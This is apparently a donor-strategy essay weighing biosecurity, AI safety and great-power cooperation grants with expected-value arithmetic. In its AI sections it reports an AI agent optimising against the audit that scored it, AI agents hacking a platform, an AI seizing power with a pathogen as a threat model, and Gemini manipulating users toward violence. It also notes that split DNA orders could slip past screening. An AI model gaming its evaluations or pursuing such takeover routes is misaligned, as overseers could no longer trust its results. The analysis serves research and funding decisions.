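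*The four pillars* proposes buying 30 million respirators for the US for less than $500 million, or under $17 each. At today's typical prices they would cost $600 million to $1.2 billion, so the plan needs bulk discounts or cheaper designs. At those prices, a donor with $10 million could buy 250,000 to 500,000 respirators. That is enough for at most 1% of essential workers, which might keep a few power stations running but would not maintain essential services across a country.

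So a donor may do better to pay for advocacy, as Founders Pledge did with two grants for better protective equipment. Suppose a $1 million campaign has a one-in-50 chance of persuading the government to spend $500 million on equipment. The expected government spending is $10 million, ten times what the donor could spend directly. These odds are invented, and persuasion may be difficult, since officials whom Founders Pledge interviewed in 2023 described a government tired of hearing about pandemics. A grant for respirators can depend on persuading a few officials, as a grant for diplomacy does.

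Laboratory tests show how well the filters work. If two people both wear masks that stop 99% of particles in each direction, only one particle in 10,000 gets from one person's lungs to the other's. But older masks don't filter exhaled air, and people take masks off to eat and talk. Someone who goes without a mask for 5% of their time near infected people inhales about 6% of the particles they would inhale unprotected, instead of 1%. Coefficient's team expects people to be careful if infection means certain death, which is plausible but can't be tested in a trial.

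Cleaner indoor air would protect people when their masks are off. *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, a RAND study (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025), recommends equipment that can give every vital workplace the equivalent of 2.5 air changes an hour. In a room that already gets one air change an hour, adding 2.5 would lower the concentration of airborne virus by about 70%. Filters and some kinds of ultraviolet light can do this.

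*The four pillars* also suggests spending $5 million to $10 million a year to find out whether ordinary people could seal and filter a building with materials at hand. The goal is for a randomly selected group to do it within two weeks and cut the pathogens inside at least a thousandfold. This is a good project for a donor who wants a clear test, because the group might fail. The plan's case for cleaner air currently rests on engineering calculations, and it calls for more research on the safety and effectiveness of some methods, such as disinfectant vapours. The Federation also suggests tying federal preparedness money to better ventilation or filtration.

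### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order can check whether the customer is legitimate and whether the sequence comes from a dangerous pathogen. On 5 November 2026 the US government announced that federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA, and machines for making it, from approved suppliers that do these checks. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*.

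The scientists interviewed welcomed the policy but saw large gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT pointed out that it doesn't cover researchers without federal money and requires checks only on sequences of at least 50 base pairs, so someone might avoid the checks by splitting an order between suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that it doesn't apply abroad or to the many machines already in laboratories. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has to make the system work at short notice, and Drew Endy of Stanford wasn't sure the institute would get the money. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful about screening in other countries, because foreign suppliers may adopt American rules to keep their American customers.

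Screening policy can also change quickly. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) recounts that American guidance was voluntary from 2010 until the Biden administration made screening a condition of federal funding. President Trump rescinded the underlying order in January 2025, and that May he ordered a new framework within 90 days. More than 400 days later, Senator Jon Ossoff wrote to the White House science office to ask what had happened to it (Ossoff 2026). The new policy arrived 18 months after the order. A Senate bill would require gene synthesis companies to screen all their customers, regardless of who funds them (Bergeson & Campbell, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). The Nuclear Threat Initiative urges Congress to extend screening beyond federal grantees (*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees.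 What about everyone else?*).

Grants can be fairly small. Founders Pledge gave $3 million to help launch an international organisation that works on practical biosecurity tools (*Our biosecurity and pandemic prevention strategy in a nutshell*). Progress is also easy to measure. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out targets for the funder Sentinel Bio. By 2030, more than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

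If the 90% applies only to suppliers that screen, meeting both targets would mean that about 72% of suppliers stop a dangerous order. But an attacker could look for one of the other 28% instead of picking a supplier at random, so Monrad and colleagues also want to keep it unclear which suppliers might let an order through. A donor who assumed that meeting the targets would cut risk by 72% would overestimate the benefit, perhaps greatly.

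### Finding an outbreak early

Ordinary tests are designed to detect known pathogens. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it could detect a new virus that spreads for weeks before anyone feels ill. Coefficient's team wants to recognise any new pathogen at least a month before most of the world would have caught it. If infections double every three days, the pathogen has to be recognised by the time about 0.1% of people have been infected, because ten more doublings would reach everyone. Recognising it at 1% would leave only about 20 days.

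The team thinks initial programmes could achieve this for less than $100 million a year, and small pilots have begun. Patel and colleagues estimate that the US would need to read 145 billion short stretches of genetic code every day from wastewater at ten major airports, and another 16 million longer ones from the noses of 10,000 volunteers. They assume that officials then act quickly and the public complies, because they want to know whether a defence is physically possible. A warning is much less useful if officials argue about it for three weeks or have no respirators to hand out.

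### From epidemics to extinction

Experts have estimated how much some of these measures would reduce the risk of a large epidemic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports estimates from 46 experts of the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With the same AI capability, it fell to 0.4% if AI companies prevented misuse of their models and governments required DNA screening.

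That is a reduction of two-thirds, but the forecast combines the two safeguards, so a donor can't tell how much of it comes from screening. A hundred thousand deaths is also only about 1 person in 80,000, far from extinction. If 1 such epidemic in 1,000 led to an existential catastrophe, the safeguards would reduce existential risk by about 1 in 120,000 a year. If it were 1 in 100,000, the reduction would be about 1 in 12 million. The experts weren't asked to estimate this fraction, which affects the result more than anything they were asked about.

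Coefficient's team links its plan to existential risk more directly. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs the programme, told 80,000 Hours that the team thinks its plan could cut the worst biological risks by at least half. If the plan cost $1 billion and halved the one-in-30 existential risk that Ord estimates for engineered pandemics, each $1 million spent would reduce existential risk by about 1 in 60,000. But most of that money would protect Americans, while Ord's estimate covers the world. If the full cost is $5 billion and the plan cuts the risk by only a tenth, each $1 million reduces it by 1 in 1.5 million.

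The team's own account of the danger, *How I think about catastrophic biological risk*, suggests that most of the existential risk from biology is indirect. An AI system might use a pathogen in an attempt to seize power, for instance. Respirators would save lives in that case, but they wouldn't necessarily stop the AI. They might still deter the attempt, or leave enough people at work to resist it, so it is hard to say how much to discount their benefit.

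### Research on AI alignment

Research on AI alignment now has measurable results too. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do some of this research. It covered ten failures, including deception, flattery of users and compliance with harmful requests. For each failure, five agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents read the literature, invented training methods, tried them on a small open model and shared the results.

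Chen and colleagues scored each method mainly by the share of the gap to perfect performance that it closed. For example, a method that raises a model's honesty from 60% of tests to 80% closes half the gap. They combined several benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve one of them scored zero overall, however well it did on the others. They also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

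Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the humans.

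The comparison favored the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 and probably owed something to luck. Even so, running five agents for 48 hours cost less in model fees than paying one human for eight hours. The agents' fees were about $4 an hour each, or $960 in total, plus computing time for the training. The human cost $1,200 at the study's rate of $150 an hour.

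In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Opus 4.8, a much more capable model than the small open ones. Its best solution scored 65% on an alignment audit, close to the 72% scored by the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that same audit, so the 65% may overstate how well the solution worked.

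Chen and colleagues don't claim that their method works for every alignment problem. It needs a benchmark, and some of the most dangerous failures may not have one, because they are rare or appear only in more capable models. They also didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry about research that nobody can easily check. Agents could produce a convincing argument that the next system is safe, with an error that neither they nor their human supervisors notice, leaving the developers confident in a system that isn't aligned.

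AI models also seem weak at deciding which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two safety proposals in 92 pairs for which experienced researchers had a clear preference. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human. Guessing would give 50%, and the margin of error was about ten percentage points, so even the best model may have done little better than chance. A LessWrong commenter said the researchers had only about ten minutes for each proposal and the model did very little thinking, so neither may have performed their best.

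An agent with a benchmark needs little judgement, because it can try 150 things and keep the one that scores highest. This may explain why Chen and colleagues also found that agents did no better when they started from a human's idea, despite the weak judgement reported in *TASTE*. For donors, this suggests that research on well-measured failures is becoming very cheap, and AI companies have the means and motive to do it themselves. Philanthropic money may add more where no good benchmark exists, or where someone has to build one.

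### Outside testing

Independent testers can find problems that a company has missed or has little reason to publicise. In one case described in Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026), FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused to endorse violence when asked directly. Google then built its own tests for manipulation and cut Gemini's compliance with such requests by more than 50 percentage points.

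Here a donor can trace a test to a change in a widely used product, which is more than most dialogues can offer. Founders Pledge has since given FAR.AI $500,000 to develop similar tests for the EU's AI Office, and $200,000 to another group, Apart Research, for related work. It also gave $63,000 to a coalition whose format for recording test results the US government's AI testing centre has adopted. (Founders Pledge raises money for these grants, so it has reason to choose its best examples.)

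The largest grant in this area is the $36 million that Coefficient gave in November 2025 to Redwood Research, a safety organisation it had helped to start. When a swarm of AI agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two main outside groups to analyse the breach. Coefficient's chief executive told Smith that this kind of expertise clearly wouldn't exist without philanthropy. He also said that government safety institutes struggle to keep staff, and that people trained at groups like Redwood could later work for regulators.

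Redwood's analysis shows that a company wanted its help. We can't yet tell how much safer the company became, and a better-protected website doesn't by itself show that the risk of extinction is lower. Persuasion tests have the same limitation. A model that refuses to promote violence is clearly safer in one respect, but an AI system that could seize power might do so without persuading anyone.

Tests also become outdated. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many biology tasks no longer provide useful information about what the latest models can do. A donor who pays for a benchmark should therefore expect to pay for its replacement, perhaps within a year or two.

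### Who gets credit for a law

Voluntary improvements can be reversed, so some donors prefer to fund work on laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. Philanthropists have funded many groups that push for AI safety legislation. But legislators, companies and voters can also support a law, and support from any of them might have been enough to pass it without the grants.

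If five groups each spent $1 million on a campaign and each claims full credit for the resulting law, donors will count the law five times. A better measure is how much each grant changed the chance that the law would pass. If that chance was already 60% and one group's work raised it to 65%, the group should get credit for 5% of the law's value. Nobody can observe the 60%, so it has to be estimated, and campaigners have an incentive to estimate it low because that makes their contribution look larger.

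The timing of a policy can mislead donors about what caused it. For example, Sentinel Bio published a strategy for DNA security in June 2026, five months before the new federal policy on DNA screening appeared. But the president had already ordered a new framework in 2025, and senators from both parties had taken up the issue.

The value of the law is also uncertain. A published safety framework reduces risk only if it makes a company more careful, and a company might publish what it already planned to do. On the other hand, defending existing institutions may be cheaper than building new ones. Founders Pledge gave $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, partly to protect the UK's AI Security Institute from weakening political support. If the institute survives, it will be about as hard to tell whether the grant saved it as whether Pugwash produced the missile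 treaty.

### Whether concrete work is more tractable

Threat-specific proposals are concrete, and people often argue that this makes the work more tractable. Founders Pledge writes of "clear and tractable interventions" against biological catastrophe. A donor can list and price these interventions, and check whether respirators, for example, were delivered, without knowing what share of the problem the interventions would solve.

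A good test result can translate into a very small reduction in existential risk, as an example with mostly invented numbers shows. Suppose AI poses a 10% existential risk, as Ord estimates, and a fifth of that, or two percentage points, comes from deceptive systems. A new method closes 85% of the deception gap in tests. There is a 5% chance that it would work equally well on systems powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and a 2% chance that developers would adopt it and wouldn't otherwise have found something as good. The expected reduction is 2 × 0.85 × 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.0017 percentage points, which is about 1 in 59,000.

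If the method closed 20% of the gap instead of 85%, the benefit would be about four times smaller. If the 5% and the 2% were each ten times too high, it would be a hundred times smaller. The donor can learn a lot about the 85% from the experiment, but almost nothing about the other two figures. Dialogues pose the same difficulty, because an organiser can say exactly who attended but has to guess whether the dialogue made war less likely.

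Concrete work still has the advantage that people can find out they were wrong. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had AI models from mid-2025. The median forecaster expected 27% of those with AI to complete the three main tasks. Only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those without AI, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

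A mistaken belief about US–China dialogue would be hard to correct so quickly. However, the correction only modestly lowered forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a later trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, they would expect the risk only to about double. They treated laboratory skill as one of several obstacles, which seems right. The result also applies to models that are now well over a year old, and Ellison and colleagues found that newer models have improved most on the difficult tasks thought to matter for real-world risk.

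Threat-specific work is more concrete, which is a reason to expect faster learning, and over ten years that could make it much more productive. This alone doesn't support Clare's guess that conflict is at least ten times harder to reduce than a specific risk. To defend that ratio, a donor would have to estimate every step from grant to reduced risk for both kinds of funding, including the steps that nobody has measured.

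### Whether AI safety can use more money

AI safety funding has roughly tripled in a year, and much more may be coming. The Counterfactual, a newsletter, argues that research can't absorb billions of dollars because only a few thousand people work on AI risk. It counts 30 to 60 grantmakers in the whole field. Coefficient's technical safety team had three investigators last year and gave away $140 million, or about $47 million per investigator. An investigator who spends 2,000 hours a year on grants would have about one hour for every $23,000.

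The best evidence on the other side comes from the same article, which quotes Julian Hazell, a grantmaker at Coefficient. Hazell's team tripled its staff in a year and roughly tripled its grants, and thinks the impact per dollar stayed about the same. On a logarithmic curve, tripling a field's funding should cut the value of an extra dollar by two-thirds. This is weak evidence because Hazell is judging the team's own grants before most of their results are known. But it suggests that good projects had gone unfunded because there were too few people to assess them.

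These two views can be reconciled if the shortage is of people who can find and check projects. Additional money would then keep most of its value if it came with such people, but lose it quickly otherwise. A donor with $10 million and no staff might therefore do more good by paying for several new grantmakers than by adding to a fund whose investigators are already overworked.

Higher salaries could attract more researchers, though slowly. Senior researchers at AI companies mostly earn $500,000 to $1 million a year, so $10 million would pay 10 to 20 of them for a year. Moving someone from work that speeds up AI to work on its safety might both slow AI development and add to safety research. But if the recruit was already doing safety research at a company, the grant may only change their employer.

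Grants can also pay for research by AI agents. In an earlier experiment described in Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, agents did 800 hours of work for about $18,000 and almost matched a model trained with correct answers. At that price, $10 million would buy more than 400,000 hours, about what 200 people work in a year. For problems with a reliable benchmark, agents may remove most of the limit on how much funding research can absorb. For other problems, doubling the number of papers doesn't help if the same few experts still have to check them all.

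The Counterfactual proposes spending billions on advertising, films and political campaigns. These could absorb the money, but the link between spending and reduced risk is even less direct than it is in research. The field's biggest film so far, a documentary about AI, had good reviews and an Oscar-winning director but took only $713,480 at the American box office. One film's poor box office doesn't show that campaigns can't work, and the AI industry evidently thinks political influence is worth paying for, since it spent $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025.

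Protective equipment has a much simpler limit, because factories can make more respirators without hiring safety researchers, and tens of millions of workers in the US alone don't have one. Returns might even rise at first, since protecting only half the staff of a power station may not keep it open. A donor who fears that AI safety can't use another $500 million could spend it on a stockpile, provided someone has arranged to store the respirators, replace their filters and deliver them to workers within a day.

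## Checking whether a grant could do harm

Most of the calculations so far assume that a grant either helps or achieves nothing, but some grants make things worse. 80,000 Hours' *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse* explains that a setback does more damage when the problem is important, and that one mistaken project changes a field's direction more when few other people work in it.

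### Adjusting for a backfire

Suppose a grant would do an amount of good *V* if it worked as intended, but has a probability *q* of doing an equal amount of harm. Its expected value is:

(1 − *q*) × *V* − *q* × *V* = (1 − 2*q*) × *V*

A 10% chance of backfiring leaves 80% of the grant's expected value, and a 30% chance leaves 40%. At 50%, the expected value is zero. Each percentage point of *q*, the chance of backfiring, removes two points of value, because when a grant backfires the donor loses the benefit and also causes an equal harm.

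For a grant that will probably have no effect, it is easier to subtract the chance of harm from the chance of success. If a series of talks has a 1% chance of success and a 0.4% chance of doing as much harm as success would do good, the net chance is 0.6%. Even a 0.4% chance of harm therefore removes 40% of the grant's expected value.

If the harm would be *k* times as large as the benefit, the multiplier becomes 1 − *q*(1 + *k*). With *q* at 30%, a harm one-tenth as large as the benefit leaves 67% of the value. A harm three times as large makes the multiplier −0.2, so the donor should keep the money.

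Kokotajlo and Oprea's *Counterproductive Altruism* describes a common case in which a project could do as much harm as good. Someone who starts a project may discourage a more competent person from starting it, and if the project then fails, the world loses the success the other person would have had. The paper also argues that a few projects may do vastly more harm than the typical bad one, just as a few do vastly more good than the typical good one. A class of grants could then do net harm even if nearly all of them help. For example, if 99 grants each do one unit of good and the hundredth does 150 units of harm, the net result is a loss of 51 units. A donor who checked 20 of them at random would have an 80% chance of seeing only successes.

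### Objections to calmer relations

Even a donor who could change foreign policy might not know which changes to push for. Researchers disagree about deterrence, and 80,000 Hours notes that they also disagree about whether diplomatic and economic ties make countries more peaceful.

Some researchers think nuclear arsenals have made great-power war rarer because each side could destroy the other, but have made smaller wars more common. The arsenals also make a great-power war much deadlier. A grant that led to arms cuts might therefore make great-power war more likely but less destructive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that large arsenals give a 20% chance of such a war, and that 1% of these wars end in an existential catastrophe. The existential risk is 0.2%. If smaller arsenals raised the chance of war to 35% but only 0.4% of wars ended in catastrophe, the risk would fall to 0.14%, although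 many more people might die in ordinary fighting. If 0.6% of wars ended in catastrophe, the risk would instead rise to 0.21%.

This is a good objection to some kinds of disarmament, but many dialogues have other aims. Rules for close encounters between warships can prevent an accidental war while leaving both sides as well armed as before. Dialogues might even strengthen deterrence. Founders Pledge notes that one side sometimes uses them to teach the other what it means by "deterrence".

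Restraint by one side can also change who wins a war. If Britain and the US had armed less in the 1930s, fascist governments would have had a better chance of winning the Second World War. The Allied victory helped spread democracy. 80,000 Hours warns that an authoritarian victor today might use digital surveillance to entrench its power worldwide.

The size of this effect depends on a guess about how likely a great-power war is to lead to permanent totalitarian rule, which Clare put at one in 10,000. In the earlier worked example, making war one percentage point less likely removed about 0.018 percentage points of existential risk. If the same grant doubled the chance of permanent totalitarian rule after a war, it would add back about 0.0035 points, a fifth of the benefit. But if the original chance were one in 1,000, doubling it would add back 0.035 points, and the grant would do more harm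 than good. Mutual restraint that both sides can verify largely avoids the problem, so a donor should ask whether a proposed agreement would bind everyone.

Close coordination may spread one bad policy everywhere. Suppose two blocs each have a 10% chance of choosing a disastrous policy. The chance that both do so is 1% if they choose independently, but 10% if they adopt a common policy. Independence is therefore valuable when one healthy bloc could rescue the other, as it might after a failed response to a pandemic. But when one bloc's mistake could ruin everyone, as with an AI system that nobody can control, a common policy is safer because it lowers the chance of at least one disastrous choice from 19% to 10%. The case for coordinating on a few dangers of this second kind is therefore stronger than the case for coordinating on everything.

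Cooperation could also grow into a permanent world regime, with no outside rival to replace it if it became oppressive, but this risk seems too small to affect an ordinary dialogue grant. A few days of talks between retired officials are very far from world government, and a war that one side won outright could produce such a regime too. The risk would deserve more weight in assessing a campaign for a powerful international authority.

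Rivalry can also speed up defensive technology, because frightened governments spend more on protection, some of which would also help in an accident. But these governments also spend more on weapons. The number of nuclear warheads in the world rose from about 300 in 1950 to over 64,000 in 1986. A donor who wants better defences can pay for them directly instead of relying on rivalry to produce them.

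### Risks inside a dialogue

One person told Founders Pledge that some dialogues are "stacked with collectors" from China's Ministry of State Security and other agencies. Delegates are expected to report back, but they can also use a dialogue to spread disinformation. If they exaggerate their country's military capabilities, the other side might spend heavily to match a weapon that doesn't exist.

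Governments have also used peace work to influence their rivals. During the Cold War, the Soviet KGB and the East German Stasi gave money to Western peace movements and placed agents in them. Even unfounded suspicion can make a dialogue less useful. A Reagan administration official called Pugwash's leaders "an unwitting tool of the Kremlin, if not worse".

One well-documented case of false reassurance involved a scientific exchange. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak* (Einsel, 1988), an American intelligence memo, reported that three Soviet health officials had come to the US National Academy of Sciences to discuss the outbreak. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard scientist, hosted them, and they had further meetings planned at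 Johns Hopkins and Harvard. One of the Soviet visitors brought autopsy records and photographs of the victims, according to The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'*.

That September, the Federation of American Scientists' *Anthrax Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* (1988) described the evidence for this and other American accusations as "largely discredited". The visit may not have caused the mistake, because some American scientists, including Meselson, were already inclined to believe the Soviet account. But American intelligence analysts had quickly dismissed the tainted-meat story, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. Meselson's *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (1993) later reported evidence that the victims had inhaled the spores. Meeting the officials in person gave American scientists no reliable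 way to tell that the story was false.

Dialogues carry other risks too. Badly run talks can undercut official diplomacy, and some unauthorised negotiations are a crime under an American law of 1799. A scientist who explains why a pathogen is worrying might reveal how to make it worse. Founders Pledge suggests six safeguards:

- Warn participants that the people they meet may report everything to their governments.
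- Debrief participants afterwards and discuss which claims might be false.
- Keep the relevant governments informed, so that the talks don't interfere with official ones.
- Choose organisers who know the subject and aren't easily fooled.
- Rule out topics that could reveal dangerous knowledge or transfer powerful capabilities.
- Ask for evidence of claims about capabilities, and tell officials when nobody provides any.

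These precautions are cheap and sensible, though Founders Pledge doesn't estimate how much harm they prevent. Two of them can conflict, because the evidence needed to prove a claim about a new weapon may be dangerous to share. Organisers of different dialogues currently do little to compare what they hear. Founders Pledge would also like them to do more of this, which could expose a coordinated disinformation campaign.

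### Research that helps the wrong people

Some AI safety research also makes AI more capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly. Founders Pledge points out that this may make models safer but demonstrably makes them more useful. Useful models attract customers and investment, which can bring more dangerous systems sooner.

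Suppose a powerful AI system has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and a grant funds a safety method that cuts this to 9%. But the method also makes AI more profitable, so the system arrives a year earlier. If other researchers would have used that year to cut the risk to 8.5%, the grant has increased the risk by half a percentage point.

The numbers are invented. A company would probably have developed such a profitable method anyway, so the grant may have brought it forward by only a few months, which would reduce both the harm and the benefit. Research with little commercial value, such as tests for rare kinds of deception, seems less likely to speed up AI or to happen without a donor.

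People make a similar argument about AI companies. One commenter on a summary of Kokotajlo and Oprea's paper claimed that the leading two or three AI labs all grew out of work on AI safety. Another replied that the labs' staff might otherwise have worked at Google or Meta, which had less of a safety culture. Nobody can observe how AI would have developed without those labs, so donors can reasonably disagree about whether the early safety work helped.

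There is better historical evidence that biological research can spread dangerous knowledge. Leitenberg writes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the Soviet programme benefited after 1945 from two books by Theodor Rosebury, who had helped to run the American wartime programme. The US Defense Department later published technical details of its biological munitions, which Soviet engineers apparently copied. One Soviet bomblet closely resembled a declassified American design, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. In 2001 the US government tried to reclassify many of the documents, but it couldn't recall reports that had circulated for more than 35 years.

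Donors should be especially careful with research on how pathogens become deadlier or how someone might evade DNA screening, because nobody can take back a published method. Respirators and air filters carry almost none of this risk. A donor should therefore estimate *q* for each biosecurity grant rather than for biosecurity as a whole.

### How the Soviet Union read American biodefence

Purely defensive work can also do harm if a rival thinks it is preparation for an attack. A government that stockpiles vaccines might want to protect its people from terrorists, or from a weapon it plans to use itself. Founders Pledge argues that a stockpile could be worse than having none if it frightened another country into developing biological weapons. Its example is the Soviet suspicion, mentioned earlier, that followed President Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in 1969.

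Zilinskas (2016) gives plenty of evidence of this suspicion in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. Scientists in secret Soviet laboratories had to attend briefings where KGB officers told them the US was still developing biological weapons. In August 1972, four Soviet officials visited a former American weapons site that was becoming a cancer research centre. Their leader, the health minister, complained that the visit was superficial. Seeing an empty building couldn't rule out that the work had moved to a university or a private company.

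American agencies may have made the problem worse. Leitenberg describes how the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell the Soviet Union that the US still had a secret offensive programme. They continued this deception after Nixon's announcement, until mid-1971. Soviet leaders approved a huge expansion of their own programme at about the same time. But the Soviet documents Leitenberg has seen date from 1986 to 1992 and never mention the deception, so its effect is unknown.

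Fear of the US was also only one of several causes. The Soviet programme began in 1928, when no other country had one, and Zilinskas lists six factors behind its later expansion. Among them, the armed forces wanted almost any new Western technology, and leaders thought they could keep the work secret. Scientists had their own reasons to support the programme. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an influential biochemist, wanted money for genetic engineering and reportedly said that the Communist Party would refuse to fund ten drugs but would fully support one weapon. He could use the American threat as an argument whether or not it was real, so more American openness might not have changed much.

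Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote a history of the programme together, so they aren't independent of each other as sources. The most important archives also remain closed. Their evidence shows that Soviet officials distrusted American biodefence, but not that this distrust caused the expansion.

A government can also knowingly make false accusations against a rival. After the US paid to convert former Soviet weapons facilities to peaceful uses, Russian officials stepped up a campaign of false allegations about American biological weapons, according to CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland. A donor can reduce misunderstanding by publishing what a stockpile contains or letting foreign experts inspect it, but these steps would do little to stop deliberate propaganda.

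### Donors with something to lose

AI safety increasingly depends on donors whose wealth comes from AI companies, and TNW points out that the grantees examine those companies' systems. Coefficient is a favourite of Anthropic executives, according to Smith, and will probably be one of the two main vehicles for the new philanthropy. Its chief executive told Smith that it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation."

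A donor who owns $1 billion of shares in an AI company would lose $100 million if a proposed safety law passed and cut the share price by 10%. Because of this conflict of interest, even a donor who sincerely wants AI to be safe may look harder for flaws in that law than in research that costs the company nothing.

*ea as a moloch nobody chose*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Anthropic employees could shape the whole field without planning to, because they share a workplace, friends, advisers and a financial interest. The essay also concedes that employees of drug companies often donate to critics of their industry. None of these sources identifies a grant that a donor's shareholdings distorted. But such distortion would be hard to detect, because researchers who expect rejection may never apply.

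Peace work has conflicts of interest too. Defence companies profit from international tension, and some foreign-policy experts benefit when governments need more of their advice. Founders Pledge recommends that money for a dialogue come from neutral countries or from a coalition of funders, so that neither side can easily dismiss the talks as foreign influence.

### Questions for either kind of grant

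A donor can ask the same six questions about a dialogue as about an alignment project. The last column separates documented harms from those that people have only argued could happen. The undocumented harms aren't necessarily smaller, because nobody could have documented a catastrophe that ended humanity.

| Question | General cooperation | Threat-specific work | Evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
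| Could success itself cause harm? | Weaker deterrence, or one bad policy everywhere | A safety method that brings dangerous AI sooner | Argued |
| Could someone misuse the knowledge? | A delegate reveals a dangerous technique | A researcher publishes one | Documented for weapons publications; argued for dialogues |
| Could it reassure people falsely? | Officials give a false account of an accident | A weak test convinces developers that an AI system is safe | Documented for scientific exchange; argued for AI |
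| Could a rival see it as hostile? | Talks look like an influence operation | Biodefence looks like a weapons programme | Suspicion documented for both; its effect on Soviet policy uncertain |
| Could a funder's interests distort it? | A government pays a peace group to promote its policies | A donor avoids projects that threaten AI shares | Soviet-bloc funding of peace groups documented; distortion by AI donors argued |
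| Could it displace something better? | Unofficial talks undercut official ones | A weak project discourages a stronger team | Argued |

A "yes" needn't rule out a grant, but the donor should ask what the grantee will do about the problem and then estimate *q*. Suppose the donor estimates *q* at 20% for a US–China dialogue, 25% for a safety method that also makes AI more useful, and 2% for respirators. The grants then keep 60%, 50% and 96% of their value, respectively. A donor who made this correction only for the dialogue would value the safety method at twice what it should be.

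## Combining the estimates into one comparison

Stephen Clare's profile of great-power conflict for 80,000 Hours compares the two kinds of work directly. Clare lists five routes by which such a conflict could cause an existential catastrophe: conventional war, nuclear war, biological weapons, AI and future technologies. Lowering tension would therefore reduce five risks at once. But Clare guesses that reducing the chance of conflict by a given amount is at least ten times harder than reducing a specific risk, such as a biological catastrophe. If so, lowering tension brings five times the benefit for ten times the difficulty, which makes specific work about twice as valuable for the same effort.

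Clare calls this calculation very rough and makes an exception for people who would be at least two or three times more effective at working on conflict. That exception is meant for people choosing a career, and it applies much less to donors because, as 80,000 Hours notes in its guide to comparing problems, they aren't contributing their own skills.

### What "five risks at once" assumes

Written out in full, the calculation is:

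Value of cooperation relative to specific work = (*s*₁*R*₁ + *s*₂*R*₂ + … + *s*₅*R*₅) ÷ (*h* × *R*)

*R*₁ to *R*₅ are the sizes of the five risks, and each *s* is the share of that risk that would disappear without conflict between great powers. *R* is the size of the specific risk the donor could work on instead, and *h* is how many times harder conflict is to reduce. Clare's answer of one half follows if all the risks are the same size, every *s* is 100% and *h* is ten.

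Clare doesn't state the first two assumptions, and neither is safe to make. Clare attributes only half of the existential risk from nuclear weapons to escalation in a major war. If the same is true of the other four risks, the comparison favors threat-specific funding over cooperation by four to one instead of two to one. If only a fifth of each risk depends on conflict, the ratio is ten to one.

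Differences in the size of the risks can matter just as much. Suppose AI is 100 times as dangerous as each of the other four. Reducing all five risks by the same proportion is then worth only 4% more than reducing AI risk alone. If doing so through cooperation is ten times as difficult, AI work is nearly ten times as effective, even if every risk depends entirely on conflict.

### The same calculation with Ord's figures

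Ord's estimates can replace the assumption of equal risks. His 1.7 percentage points for great-power war already account for the size of each danger and how much it depends on war, so that figure can replace the whole top line of the formula. The donor can compare it with Ord's 10 points for AI or 3.3 for engineered pandemics. All three figures are personal judgements, and 1.7 points is the most he attributes to war.

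Suppose a programme on AI removes 1% of AI risk, or 0.1 points. To remove 0.1 points at the same cost, a cooperation programme would have to cut war-related risk by 5.9%. So cooperation breaks even with AI work if its relative reduction per dollar is about six times as large. The same sum for other risks gives very different results:

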